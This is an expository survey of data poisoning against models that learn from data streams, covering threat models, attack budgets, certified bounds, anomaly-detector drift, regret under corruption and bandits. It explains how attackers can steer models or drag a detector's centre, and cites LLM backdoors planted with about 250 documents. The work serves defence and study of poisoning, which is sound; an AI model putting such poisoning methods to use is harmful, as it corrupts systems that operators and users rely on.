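# How far a poisoned data stream can steer a model that keeps learning

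## What it means for a learning model to be steered through its data

Data poisoning means altering or inserting training data to change what a model learns. Most research on it assumes that a developer collects a dataset, trains a model on it once, and deploys the model with its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) frozen. Some models keep updating after deployment by learning from a data stream, which is a series of training examples or batches that arrive over time. Cursor, a company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, has described training its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept and reject. That model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company rolls out new versions frequently throughout the day. For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor reports that feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit.

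When a model keeps learning from its users, each user contributes a little to its training data, and some may want to steer the model for their own purposes. Researchers who study poisoned data streams try to work out how far those users could steer it and to prove limits on their influence.

### The update rule and the running average

An update rule is the function that turns the current parameters and a new example into the next parameters. Write θₜ for the parameters at step t, zₜ for the example that arrives at that step, and F for the rule:

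θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ)

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) and *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) both start from this equation. F can be almost anything, but in practice it is usually one step of gradient descent. A loss ℓ measures how badly the model did on the new example, and the step moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss: F(θ, z) = θ − η∇ℓ(θ, z). The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

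The simplest case worth having is a model whose only job is to estimate the average of the numbers it receives. Take as the loss half the squared distance between estimate and example. The gradient is then the old estimate minus the new example, and the gradient step works out to

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new example.

This is a running average. With η = 0.1, a current estimate of 5 moves to 5.3 when an 8 arrives. Bose and colleagues use the same rule for their first worked certificate, with optional random noise as a defence.

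### Why a stream differs from a fixed model or a fixed dataset

Poisoning changes a model's parameters, so it can affect every prediction the model makes afterwards. The better-known evasion attacks leave the parameters alone and make a small change to an input, such as a few pixels of an image, so that a finished model gets it wrong. The damage is limited to that input. Because poisoning acts through training, it is also harder to prove anything about. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Gradient Training* that a proof about evasion has to cover the possible changes to one input, whereas a proof about poisoning has to cover every dataset the attacker could have produced and the training run that would have followed from each. A backdoor attack combines the two by poisoning the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its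 input.

In a stream, the effects of poisoning persist and add up. Suppose an attacker replaces one example in the running average with a number 10 higher. With η = 0.1, the estimate is then 1 higher than it would have been with clean data. This difference is the drift, the distance between the model trained on the poisoned stream and the one the clean stream would have produced. The rule keeps nine tenths of the old estimate at each step, so the drift falls only to 0.9 after one clean example and is still about 0.35 after ten. If the attacker instead raises three examples in a row by 10, the drift grows from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71.

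The position of the poisoned examples in the stream also matters. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) trained linear classifiers by gradient descent on streams of 400 examples and let a simulated attacker modify a limited number of them. When the attacker's goal concerned only the final classifier, and the learning rate stayed constant or decayed slowly, the attacks that searched for good positions mostly modified examples at the end of the stream. With a fast-decaying learning rate, they mostly modified examples at the beginning. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that under fast decay the classifier depends heavily on its first few examples because later ones hardly change it. An attacker who ignored the order did worse than the best attack that exploited it.

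A stream also lets the attacker see the effect of each change before making the next. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a control problem. At each step, their attacker sees the current model and the incoming example and chooses how much to alter that example, weighing a penalty for the alteration against progress towards a goal. The attacker does not know which examples will come next and has to plan using a guess based on past data. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) also notes that someone who intercepts the stream must predict both the future data and the future states of the model, including the effect of their own earlier changes.

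### Four threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, where in the data they can act, and what they want. Four threat models recur in this literature. Wang and Chaudhuri introduced the names semi-online and fully-online, and *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) tightened the definitions into the versions shown here.

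| Threat model | What the attacker knows | Where the attacker acts | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, poisoned once | The dataset, and usually the training procedure | Anywhere in the dataset, before training begins | Harm from the finished model |
| Semi-online | The entire clean stream, in order | Inserts up to K examples at any position | A particular final model, or high final error |
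| Fully-online | The stream up to the present step | Inserts examples only at pre-specified positions | High total loss on clean examples over the whole stream |
| Adaptive, or dynamic | The model's full history so far | Chooses each poisoned example in response, at whichever steps the budget allows | Often high average loss over time |

"Fully-online" means different things in the 2018 and 2019 versions. In the 2018 paper, both kinds of attacker know the whole stream and can modify any K examples. They differ only in whether their objective depends on the last model or sums over all the models. The 2019 attacker is much weaker, closer to someone who feeds a system from one compromised source at set times, so a result about one version does not necessarily apply to the other.

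Nearly all of this work assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the model and how it learns. Wang and Chaudhuri justify this by arguing that secrecy is a poor defence, since attackers can often reverse-engineer a system. Even if the assumption overstates what a real attacker knows, it is safe for proving an upper limit on harm, because an attacker who knows less can do no more damage.

Watching the run doesn't help an attacker if the update rule has no randomness and the attacker already knows every clean example to come, since they can simulate the entire run beforehand. It helps when the attacker has something left to find out, such as what the next clean examples will be. This bears on a disagreement about what existing proofs cover. Bose and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, all earlier certified work dealt with static attackers. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact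 Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, maintain that their white-box setting also covers adaptive attackers. Both claims seem defensible. A proof that covers every permitted poisoned version of one particular stream does cover an adaptive attacker on that stream, because whatever the attacker does in response, the outcome is one of those versions. But it doesn't limit in advance how far an attacker can steer the model on a stream whose clean examples have yet to arrive. Bose and colleagues address that case, with clean data drawn at random from a distribution.

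### Three kinds of budget

Without some limit on the attacker there is nothing to prove. A single example of unlimited size could move a running average anywhere. The limit is the attack budget, and it comes in three kinds:

- A share of the examples. Bose and colleagues assume that each step is poisoned with a fixed probability ε, so that a budget of 1% means about one step in a hundred, for as long as the stream runs.
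- A count of examples. The attacker may alter, replace or insert at most some fixed number, however long the stream is.
- A size of change per example. The attacker may move each altered example only so far from its original value. Zhang and colleagues put a price on size instead of a hard cap, so that larger changes cost the attacker more.

Papers often combine these limits. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues consider attackers who modify up to n examples by a bounded amount each, and attackers who replace up to n examples with anything inside a fixed range. Such a range almost always exists, either because the data have natural limits or because the operator filters or clips incoming data.

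On a short dataset, a share and a count are two ways of writing the same thing. On a growing stream they come apart:

| Length of stream | Examples in a 1% share | Share that 250 examples make up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.025% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00025% |

An attacker who writes a fixed number of fake reviews adds a fixed amount of poison, while one who runs 1% of a platform's accounts controls a share of the data and can add more as the platform grows. A bound on the damage from the first attacker can therefore greatly understate the damage from the second.

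Whether the harm depends more on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data is partly an empirical matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a case where the number clearly matters more. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text, so that a trigger phrase would make the model produce gibberish. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked about equally well at every size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the text, which for the largest model would be roughly 155,000 documents of the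 same length.

This is not a general law. The trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so clean examples do little to contradict what the model learned from the poisoned ones. Even so, when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data after planting a different backdoor, its success rate slowly fell. In a running average, every clean example directly reduces the poison's effect. If 250 poisoned examples are spread evenly over a million steps, they arrive 4,000 steps apart, and with η = 0.1 the effect of each has long since faded when the next arrives. A constant 1% share of poisoned examples would keep shifting the average indefinitely.

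### What a guarantee can bound

A certificate is a proved upper bound on the harm any attacker within a stated budget can do. Harm can mean several things, and certificates that sound similar often bound different kinds of harm.

Some certificates bound the parameters. The framework of Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues follows the reachable set, meaning all the parameter values that some permitted attack could produce at a given step. Computing that set exactly is intractable for all but the simplest models, so the method encloses it in a larger and simpler region and carries the region through training one update at a time. A region of this kind can then be turned into a bound on predictions or on loss, because

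worst harm over all permitted datasets ≤ worst harm over all parameters in the region.

A linear classifier shows how a bound on a model's weights becomes a guarantee about its predictions. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose a certificate guarantees that poisoning can move the weight vector by at most 0.2. For an input of length 1, the total can then change by at most 0.2. If the clean model gives that input a total of 0.5, no attack covered by the certificate can flip the prediction.

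Converting in the other direction works less well. A model can satisfy a bound on average loss over ordinary inputs and still fail completely on one rare input, which is what backdoors exploit. The poisoned models of Souly and colleagues wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent, so checking their loss on ordinary text would have revealed little. A parameter bound can overstate the danger, because the enclosing region usually contains parameter values that no attack can reach, and the worst of those may be far worse than any that an attack can reach.

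Guarantees also differ in when they apply. One may hold for the final model, for the model at every step, or for an average over time. If a model serves users while it learns, its final state matters no more than earlier ones, and an average over time can hide a period of large error. For example, if a running average drifts by 10 for 100 steps out of 10,000 and is otherwise unaffected, its mean drift is 0.1, but anyone who used it during those 100 steps got an estimate that was off by 10. Bose and colleagues bound the average loss over an unlimited run. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues enclose the parameters at every step, though they mostly use the region for the last step.

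### Attacks from below, certificates from above

A successful attack gives a lower bound on worst-case harm, and a certificate gives an upper bound. In their image-classification tests, Bose and colleagues ran three simple attacks against an online linear classifier, with poison shares from 1% to 5%, and plotted the damage beside their certificate. The damage stayed below the certified bound throughout, as it must if the proof is right. The plot doesn't show how much of the gap between the damage and the bound could be closed by a stronger attack, and how much by a tighter proof.

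A certificate is sound if its bound is never too low, so that whatever it rules out is impossible within the budget. It is complete if its bound is exact. Soundness is essential, while completeness mostly depends on how much computation is available. A sound method can still be useless if, for example, it proves only that accuracy will not fall below 0%.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues build a complete method by writing the attacker's choices, every training update and the final test as one large optimisation problem for a solver. Any solution the solver finds is a real attack, and any limit it proves is a sound certificate. The answer is exact when the best attack found reaches the proven limit. With an hour of computing per problem and a linear classifier trained on 100 points, this happened only for attackers who could flip fewer than six labels. When attackers could flip six or more, the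 solver still returned valid upper bounds. The existing incomplete methods certified an accuracy of 0% on the same small problems.

The proofs in both papers by Sosnin's group assume that the model's starting parameters, the order of the training data and settings such as the learning rate are fixed, so a certificate computed for one random seed does not carry over to another.

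## How far a running average or linear model can be moved

For a running average, the question has an exact answer, because the effects of separate poisoned examples add up. Suppose the attacker changes the example at step t by an amount δₜ, and write dₜ for the drift. The clean average and the poisoned one follow the same rule, so subtracting one from the other gives

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) dₜ + η δₜ.

The clean examples cancel out of the drift, so an attacker who wants to maximise it gains nothing from watching the stream if the budget limits only the size of each change.

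Applying the rule repeatedly turns the drift into a weighted sum:

drift = η × (latest change) + η(1 − η) × (the change before it) + η(1 − η)² × (the one before that) + …

The weight on each change depends only on its age, and the newest changes weigh most. An attacker who can change k examples by at most Δ each therefore moves the final average furthest by changing the last k, all by Δ and in the same direction. The resulting drift is Δ × (1 − (1 − η)ᵏ). With η = 0.1 and Δ = 10, three changes produce the drift of 2.71 worked out earlier, and twenty produce 8.78.

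Much of this carries over to linear regression, in which the model multiplies an input x by weights θ to predict a target y. One gradient step on half the squared error is

new θ = θ + η (y − θ·x) x.

If the attacker changes only the target, by δ, the same subtraction gives

new drift = drift − η (drift·x) x + η δ x.

In a linear model, the effects of changed targets still add up. Changed inputs are harder to analyze, because the input also determines how much of the earlier drift an update removes, so one poisoned input alters the effect of the others. In neural networks, even the effects of changed targets don't add up.

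### A ceiling on drift

Many bounds need less than an exact sum. Suppose that each update shrinks existing drift by a factor of ρ or smaller, with ρ below 1, and that the attack adds at most c per step. The drift is at most c after one step, c + ρc after two, and after t steps

c (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ⁻¹) = c (1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ), which is always less than c/(1 − ρ).

At a drift of c/(1 − ρ), each update removes exactly as much as the attacker can add.

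For the running average, ρ is 1 − η and c is ηΔ, so the ceiling is Δ. The learning rate cancels, so lowering it slows a persistent attacker but doesn't reduce how far they can push the average. An attacker who poisons every example gets halfway to the ceiling in about 7 examples with η = 0.1 and in about 700 with η = 0.001. If each example is poisoned with probability ε, the drift is at most εΔ on average.

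The argument depends on two conditions that can easily fail. The update has to shrink drift in every direction, but a regression step shrinks it only along the current input. The value of c also has to stay the same wherever the model has moved.

### A detector that re-centres on what it accepts

The second condition fails in a simple anomaly detector that security systems have used to spot unusual network traffic. The detector stores the average of past data as a centre and accepts any new point within a radius r of it. To keep up with changing traffic, it updates the centre with the points it accepts. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010; journal version 2012) works out how far an attacker can drag the centre.

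The attacker knows the detector's current state and can send new points but can't alter stored ones. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious point that initially lies outside its radius. Because the detector discards anything too far away, the best move is to place each new point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the target. Each point moves the centre and boundary slightly toward the target, so the next point can go further out.

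In a running average with η = 1/n, a point at distance r from the current centre moves the centre by r/n, however far it has already travelled. The attacker's points always lie ahead of the centre, so nothing pulls it back. In effect ρ is 1, so the ceiling c/(1 − ρ) no longer applies.

How fast the centre moves depends on how the detector remembers past data. If it averages over everything, n original points plus i attack points, each new point counts for less than the one before. The steps are r/(n+1), r/(n+2) and so on, and their sum is at most r·ln(1 + i/n). A detector that has to adapt usually keeps its memory at a fixed size n, and Kloft and Laskov considered several ways of making room for a new point:

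| Memory rule | What the detector drops | Movement after i attack points |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | Nothing | At most r·ln(1 + i/n) |
| Average-out | One point's worth of the current average | Exactly r·i/n |
| Random-out | A random stored point | r·i/n on average |
| Oldest-out | The oldest stored point | Also feasible with a linear number of points |
| Nearest-out | The stored point closest to the new one | No formula; linear in simulations |

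Average-out is the running average with η = 1/n. For oldest-out, Kloft and Laskov argue that the linear result carries over because the attacker knows which point will be removed next. The attacker can do somewhat better, because the oldest points lie around the original centre and replacing one of them moves the centre by more than r/n. After replacing all n points, the attacker has moved the centre about 1.7 radii instead of 1.

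Kloft and Laskov simulated nearest-out with 100 stored points in 2 to 100 dimensions. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, although the rule looks safer because a new point can only replace a similar one. In few dimensions the centre moved about as far as under full memory, and in many dimensions it moved faster than under average-out.

The gap between full and fixed memory is large when the target is far away. With 1,000 past points, the attacker needs:

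| Distance to move the centre | Full memory | Constant step of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 points | 1,000 points |
| 2 radii | about 6,400 points | 2,000 points |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 points | 5,000 points |

Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006 that the number of points needed to move a full-memory detector grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov doubt that this protection helps much in practice, because a detector that never forgets also can't follow legitimate changes. If the true average shifts after 100,000 points, a plain average over all the data needs another 100,000 to get halfway to the new value. A running average with a fixed step of 1/1,000 needs about 700.

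The protection also nearly disappears when the target is close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 classes of known exploits against web requests recorded at a German research institute, and found that the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Moving the centre by 0.18 radii takes 180 points with a constant step of 1/1,000 and about 197 with full memory. In their tests with this data, the detector started with 250 training points and used the nearest-out rule, and every attack succeeded after a number of overwrites equal to at most 35% of that starting count.

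### Clean traffic as a restoring force

So far the attacker has supplied every point. A working detector also receives clean points, which are centred on the original position and so pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov modelled this for the average-out rule. Each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability ε and is clean otherwise. They initially assumed that the detector accepts every clean point, however far the centre has moved.

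Let D be the distance moved, in radii. Its expected value follows

next D = (1 − (1 − ε)/n) × D + ε/n.

This has the shrinking form again, with ρ = 1 − (1 − ε)/n and c = ε/n, and the ceiling is

c/(1 − ρ) = ε/(1 − ε).

At a 5% attacker share, the centre settles about 0.053 radii from where it began, however long the attack continues. At 20% it settles at 0.25 radii, and at 50% at one full radius. The memory size cancels out of these limits, as the learning rate did earlier. With n = 1,000 and a 5% share, the centre covers half the distance to its limit in about 730 points and 95% of it in about 3,150.

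This ceiling applies to the average over many runs, so in any single run the centre can exceed it for a while. Kloft and Laskov also bounded the variance, which goes to zero as the memory and the length of the attack grow. When a detector has a short memory, its centre varies more from run to run.

Rearranging the formula shows that an attacker needs at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic to move the centre by D radii. For the 20 exploit classes, this minimum ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks for one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. The attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. This agrees closely with the prediction, but the test covered one exploit and a small sample from one web server. On a busy site, an attacker would find it hard to produce 15% of all requests.

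### When the detector rejects clean points

A real detector applies its radius to clean and poisoned points alike. Once the centre has moved, some clean points on the far side fall outside the boundary, and the detector discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back.

An artificial example shows that the 0.053 limit can fail badly. Take a one-dimensional detector with centre 0 and radius 1, whose clean readings are +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the attacker nudges the centre to 0.01, the detector rejects readings of −1, which are now 1.01 away. It still accepts readings of +1, which pull the centre in the attacker's direction. At a 5% attacker share, the centre settles at the position D where the attacker's push of 0.05 equals the pull from the accepted clean readings, 0.475 × (D − 1). That gives D ≈ 1.105, about 21 times the 0.053 limit.

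At a 40% share, the centre moves without limit. It would balance at D = 2.33, but beyond D = 2 the detector also rejects the +1 readings, which leaves no clean readings to hold the centre back. The formula for the case where the detector accepts all clean points would give a limit of 0.67.

This detector is fragile even without an attacker, since a chance imbalance in the clean readings could start the same slide. Its false alarm rate, the share of clean points it rejects, would also rise to 50%, which an operator should notice. Kloft and Laskov build their repair on that. They assume the operator monitors the false alarm rate, and if it passes a cap α, restores a safe centre and switches learning off for a time. For clean data distributed symmetrically around the original centre, they prove that the expected movement is at most

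(ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α)) radii.

With α = 0 this reduces to ε/(1 − ε). At a 5% attacker share it gives:

| Cap on false alarms | Ceiling on expected movement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.053 radii |
| 0.5% | 0.058 radii |
| 2.5% | 0.080 radii |
| 50% | 1.1 radii |
| 90% | 9.5 radii |
| 100% (no cap) | No limit |

The 50% row matches the artificial example exactly, so the bound is tight in that case. On the web traffic, Kloft and Laskov found a cap of 0.5% workable, with the detector's normal false alarm rate set at 0.1%. An operator has to estimate the false alarm rate reliably before the new data can do harm, so Kloft and Laskov suggest caching incoming points, for example for 24 hours, before training on them.

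An attacker who pushes the false alarm rate over the cap can stop the detector from learning. Kloft and Laskov leave out attacks that aim to cause false alarms, so their analysis doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do this way.

### A worst-case guarantee for linear regression

The regression step given earlier is called the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule in signal processing, where engineers have long used it to adapt filters to incoming signals. In *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath gave a guarantee for this rule that makes no assumption about how the errors in the data arise. H∞ is control theory's term for the largest ratio of output energy to input energy, where energy means a sum of squares.

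Suppose that true weights θ* exist and that each target equals the true output plus a disturbance v, which may be noise, poison or both. Let e be the difference between the true output and the model's prediction, before it updates on that example. Hassibi and colleagues show that, over any stream,

sum of e² ≤ sum of v² + |θ* − θ₀|²/η,

where θ₀ is the starting guess. The total squared error can never exceed the total squared disturbance plus a fixed charge for starting in the wrong place.

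The proof follows the squared distance between the current weights and θ*. Expanding one update shows that this distance, divided by η, changes by

−2e² − 2ev + η|x|²(e + v)².

If η|x|² is at most 1, the last term is at most (e + v)², and the whole expression is at most v² − e². So whenever the error is larger in magnitude than the disturbance, the update brings the weights closer to the truth. Since the distance to the truth cannot fall below zero, adding up all the steps gives the bound.

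The learning rate must therefore stay below 1/|x|² for every input that arrives, including the attacker's. An attacker who sends an input with η|x|² = 3 can make the update overshoot, doubling the error in that direction and reversing its sign. The guarantee doesn't apply unless the operator limits |x|.

No rule that predicts each output from past data can guarantee a lower ratio, provided the inputs keep carrying signal. An adversary can choose disturbances that make every observation match the starting guess. The observations then contain no evidence that the starting weights are wrong, and a learner that keeps those weights has an error as large as the disturbance at every step.

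If an attacker adds 1 to the targets of 100 examples in an otherwise noiseless stream, the bound on total squared error rises by 100, however long the stream runs. If the attacker instead controls 1% of the examples, the bound limits only the average squared error per example. Ordinary noise also counts as disturbance, so the bound can be loose on noisy data even without an attacker. Hassibi and colleagues call estimators of this kind "over conservative".

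The guarantee also barely limits the model's weights in directions that clean data rarely covers. Suppose one input feature never appears in the clean stream, and the attacker sends examples containing only that feature, at a value of 0.01, with targets that are 1 too high. With η = 0.5, each update adds 0.005 to the feature's weight and removes only 0.005% of the existing error, so the ceiling on the weight error, c/(1 − ρ), is 0.005/0.00005 = 100. After 20,000 such examples, the weight is wrong by about 63. The prediction is off by about 0.63 on the attacker's inputs, which is well within the guarantee, but by about 63 on an ordinary user's input with that feature at 1.

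Hassibi and colleagues compared least mean squares with recursive least squares, which refits the weights to the entire history at every step. On a toy problem with inputs of +1 or −1, the worst-case ratio grew with the number of observations for recursive least squares but stayed at one for least mean squares. The worst disturbance they found was strong at first and then faded.

This differs from the detector results, where remembering everything was the safest choice, because the poison arrives at a different time. On the toy problem, recursive least squares is essentially an average over all past data. Kloft and Laskov's attacker arrives after n clean points, and a full average resists late poison because each new point has little weight. For the same reason, it is slow to shed early poison. A constant learning rate forgets early and late poison at the same speed.

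For neural networks, the guarantee holds only when training starts close enough to the true weights and the disturbances are small enough.

### Tracking a quantity that moves

A Kalman filter estimates something that changes over time, such as the position of an aircraft, from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the current value, then moves that prediction a fraction of the way toward the new measurement. The fraction depends on how much noise the designer expects. If the quantity wanders at random and the noise levels are constant, the fraction settles to a fixed value and the filter becomes a running average.

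The filter is accurate when the noise behaves as expected, but it has no built-in defence against a false measurement. If the fraction is 0.1, a measurement that is wrong by 1,000 moves the estimate by 100, and a larger error moves it further. Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath warn in *H∞ Optimality of the LMS Algorithm* that the filter's worst-case ratio of error to disturbance "may be quite large".

*Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) proves how well a more careful estimator can do when an adversary corrupts some of the measurements and can coordinate the corruptions over time. The estimator doesn't know which measurements are clean. With many measurements of one fixed quantity, a robust method can discard outliers and close in on the truth. Here the quantity keeps moving and is measured only once per time step, so even without an adversary nobody can recover its true path to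 arbitrary accuracy. A guarantee about distance from the truth is therefore too much to expect.

The paper compares its robust estimator with an ideal Kalman smoother that is told which measurements are clean. A Kalman smoother is a version of the Kalman filter that uses the whole record of measurements to estimate the whole path. The paper proves that the robust estimator's path is competitive with the ideal smoother's when paths are scored by their log-probability given the clean measurements. When no measurements are corrupted, the robust estimator is, with high probability, identical to the ordinary smoother, so the protection reduces accuracy very little on clean data.

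The score restricts the path tightly only where clean measurements show what the quantity was. During a long run of corrupted measurements, there may be little clean information about its value, so two paths that are far apart can score almost equally well.

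## What regret bounds promise when some rounds are corrupted

The guarantee for least mean squares measures errors against a set of true weights. Online convex optimisation, a general theory of learning from streams, instead compares the learner with the best single model anyone could have chosen after seeing the whole stream, so it doesn't need true weights.

In each round t, the learner commits to parameters θₜ, sees a loss function ℓₜ and pays ℓₜ(θₜ). The regret after T rounds is

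regret = sum of ℓₜ(θₜ) − sum of ℓₜ(u),

where u is the fixed choice of parameters with the lowest total loss. The classical result is

regret ≤ DG√T.

The regret bound requires each loss to be convex, meaning that its graph never falls below any of its tangents. The parameters must also stay in a convex region no more than D across, and no gradient may be longer than G. The learner takes gradient steps with a learning rate of D/(G√T), and if a step leaves the region, it moves to the nearest point inside. Zinkevich proved a bound of this kind in 2003, and *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) describes its order as optimal.

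The proof tracks the squared distance between θₜ and u. Write gₜ for the gradient at θₜ. One step gives

|θₜ₊₁ − u|² ≤ |θₜ − u|² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − u) + η²G².

When we add this up over all rounds, the intermediate distances cancel, which leaves

sum of gₜ·(θₜ − u) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With the learning rate above, the right-hand side equals DG√T. The left-hand side is the linearised regret. By convexity, ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(u) is at most gₜ·(θₜ − u), so the ordinary regret is no larger than the linearised regret.

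With D = 2 and G = 1, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 200, or 0.02 per round, and this per-round bound shrinks as the stream grows. The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from, so the bound would hold even if an attacker wrote all of them. That makes it look like protection against poisoning.

### Low regret on poisoned data

Suppose a model estimates a number between −1 and +1, and its loss is the distance between the estimate and the example. The model starts at −1 and every clean example is −1, but the attacker replaces them all with +1. With a learning rate of 0.02 over 10,000 rounds, the estimate climbs to +1 in 100 rounds and stays there. Its loss on these examples totals 101 during the climb and is zero afterwards.

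The best fixed estimate for this stream is +1, which has zero loss, so the regret is 101, within the bound of 200. The drift is 2, the full width of the region. On the clean examples, the same sequence of estimates would have had a total loss of about 19,900. The bound doesn't limit this loss because the attacker's examples also determine which fixed model the learner is compared with.

Regret can also be near zero on a partly poisoned stream even when the learner does badly on the untouched rounds. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) describes a learner with two options, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each round the attacker swaps the two rewards with probability one half, which makes the options look identical. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner who picks at random gets a total reward of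 about 5,000, and so does someone who always picks the better option, so the regret is about zero. On the 5,000 or so untouched rounds, the better option gives about 5,000 and the learner gets only about 2,500. That regret of 2,500 is canceled by a regret of about −2,500 on the swapped rounds.

*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) shows that a bidding algorithm in repeated auctions can have negative regret and still be open to strategic manipulation. In that setting, low linearised regret is enough to rule out the manipulation.

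### Counting only the clean rounds

The fix is to sum regret over only the clean rounds, without telling the learner which rounds are clean. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021) call this robust regret in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*. It is also called clean regret.

If the operator knows G and clips longer gradients to that length, the earlier proof needs only a small change. The linearised regret over all rounds is still at most DG√T. A corrupted round can hide at most DG of the learner's losses by contributing −DG to that sum. With k corrupted rounds,

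clean regret ≤ DG√T + DGk.

As long as k is below √T, the attack adds less than the ordinary regret bound already allows.

Van Erven and colleagues deal with the harder case in which the operator doesn't know G and corrupted gradients can be any length. Their filter keeps a list of the k + 1 longest gradients so far and skips any round whose gradient is more than twice as long as the shortest one on the list. At most k gradients on the list are corrupted, so at least one is clean, and the learner never trains on a gradient more than twice as long as the longest clean one.

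The filter also discards some clean rounds, including almost all clean rounds among the first k, while the list is filling up. But every gradient it discards joins the list, so the threshold at least doubles with every k + 1 discarded rounds. The total cost of discarding clean rounds therefore doesn't grow with the length of the stream. Combined with online gradient descent, the filter guarantees

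clean regret ≤ 2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2),

where G is now the length of the longest clean gradient. The table divides this bound by T, with D = 2 and G = 1, for the two kinds of budget that come apart on a growing stream. The worst possible value is 2.

| Rounds | Clean regret per round, 250 corrupted rounds | Clean regret per round, 1% of rounds corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.247 | 0.125 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0061 | 0.084 |
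| 100,000,000 | 0.00042 | 0.080 |

Against a fixed count the guarantee keeps improving, but against a fixed share it levels off.

No algorithm can avoid clean regret proportional to k. In the lower bound of van Erven and colleagues, each example pushes the model up or down at random. After the first k rounds, the attacker declares either all the upward pushes or all the downward pushes in those rounds to be corrupted. The learner sees the same examples in both cases, and its expected clean regret is at least DGk/4. A similar bound holds for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction. Ordinary regret for those losses grows only with log T, so the number of corrupted rounds a learner can tolerate without its regret growing faster falls from about √T to about log T.

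The paper that proposes the filter does give a case where a constant share of outliers does no lasting harm, but the gradients must be independent draws from one distribution and the outliers must be the longest of them. These conditions fit faulty sensors better than an attacker, who can send poisoned data with gradients of ordinary length.

### A short attack inside a low average

If the attacker controls only 150 consecutive rounds out of 10,000, the same estimator moves from −1 to +1 in the first 100 poisoned rounds and stays there for the other 50. It then needs 100 clean rounds to return to −1.

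The clean regret is 101 over 9,850 clean rounds, or about 0.01 per round, while the simple bound above allows 500. Scoring the attacked rounds against their true examples as well raises the total to only 300, or 0.03 per round. Yet the estimate was off by at least 1 for about 150 rounds, and by the maximum possible amount for about 50 of those. That is enough for an attacker who needs the model to be wrong at one particular time.

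The filter might not help, because this loss has the same slope everywhere. If the clean examples were noisy, their gradients would be as large as those of the poisoned examples, and the filter would let the attack through. Adaptive regret, which measures regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds, doesn't help either if it uses the observed data. Inside the attack window, it compares the learner with the best model for the attacker's examples, which favours a learner that follows the attacker quickly.

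The bounded region limits the damage in this example, because the estimate can't go beyond +1. Many models have no such limit. Zhang and Cutkosky simulated a standard algorithm for unbounded parameters, whose estimates can grow exponentially fast to reach distant targets. The right answer was 1 throughout, but when they reversed the sign of 20 consecutive gradients out of 400, the estimate moved exponentially far from it.

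One algorithm clips gradients and adds a regulariser that penalises large parameters. It guarantees regret of order |u|G(√T + k), up to logarithmic factors, against every fixed model u. Here T is the number of rounds, k is the number of corrupted rounds, and G bounds the size of the true gradients. The regret includes the true loss on every round, even the corrupted ones. For u = 0 the bound is a small constant however many rounds the attacker corrupts. If u = 0 represents a safe default, the learner never does much worse in total than the default would have. This guarantee requires the algorithm to know G, and corruption adds more to the regret bound when it doesn't.

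### When the learner sees only what it chooses

So far the learner has seen a full loss function in every round. In a bandit problem, it picks one of K options, called arms, and sees only the reward of that arm. A website choosing which advertisement to show faces this problem, since it learns nothing about the ones it didn't show.

Poison can do lasting harm here because an early mistake stops the learner from collecting the data that would correct it. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point to active arm elimination, a standard method that tries every arm in turn and drops those that look clearly worse. An attacker who corrupts a number of early rounds proportional to log T can make the method drop the best arm. The method never tries that arm again, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

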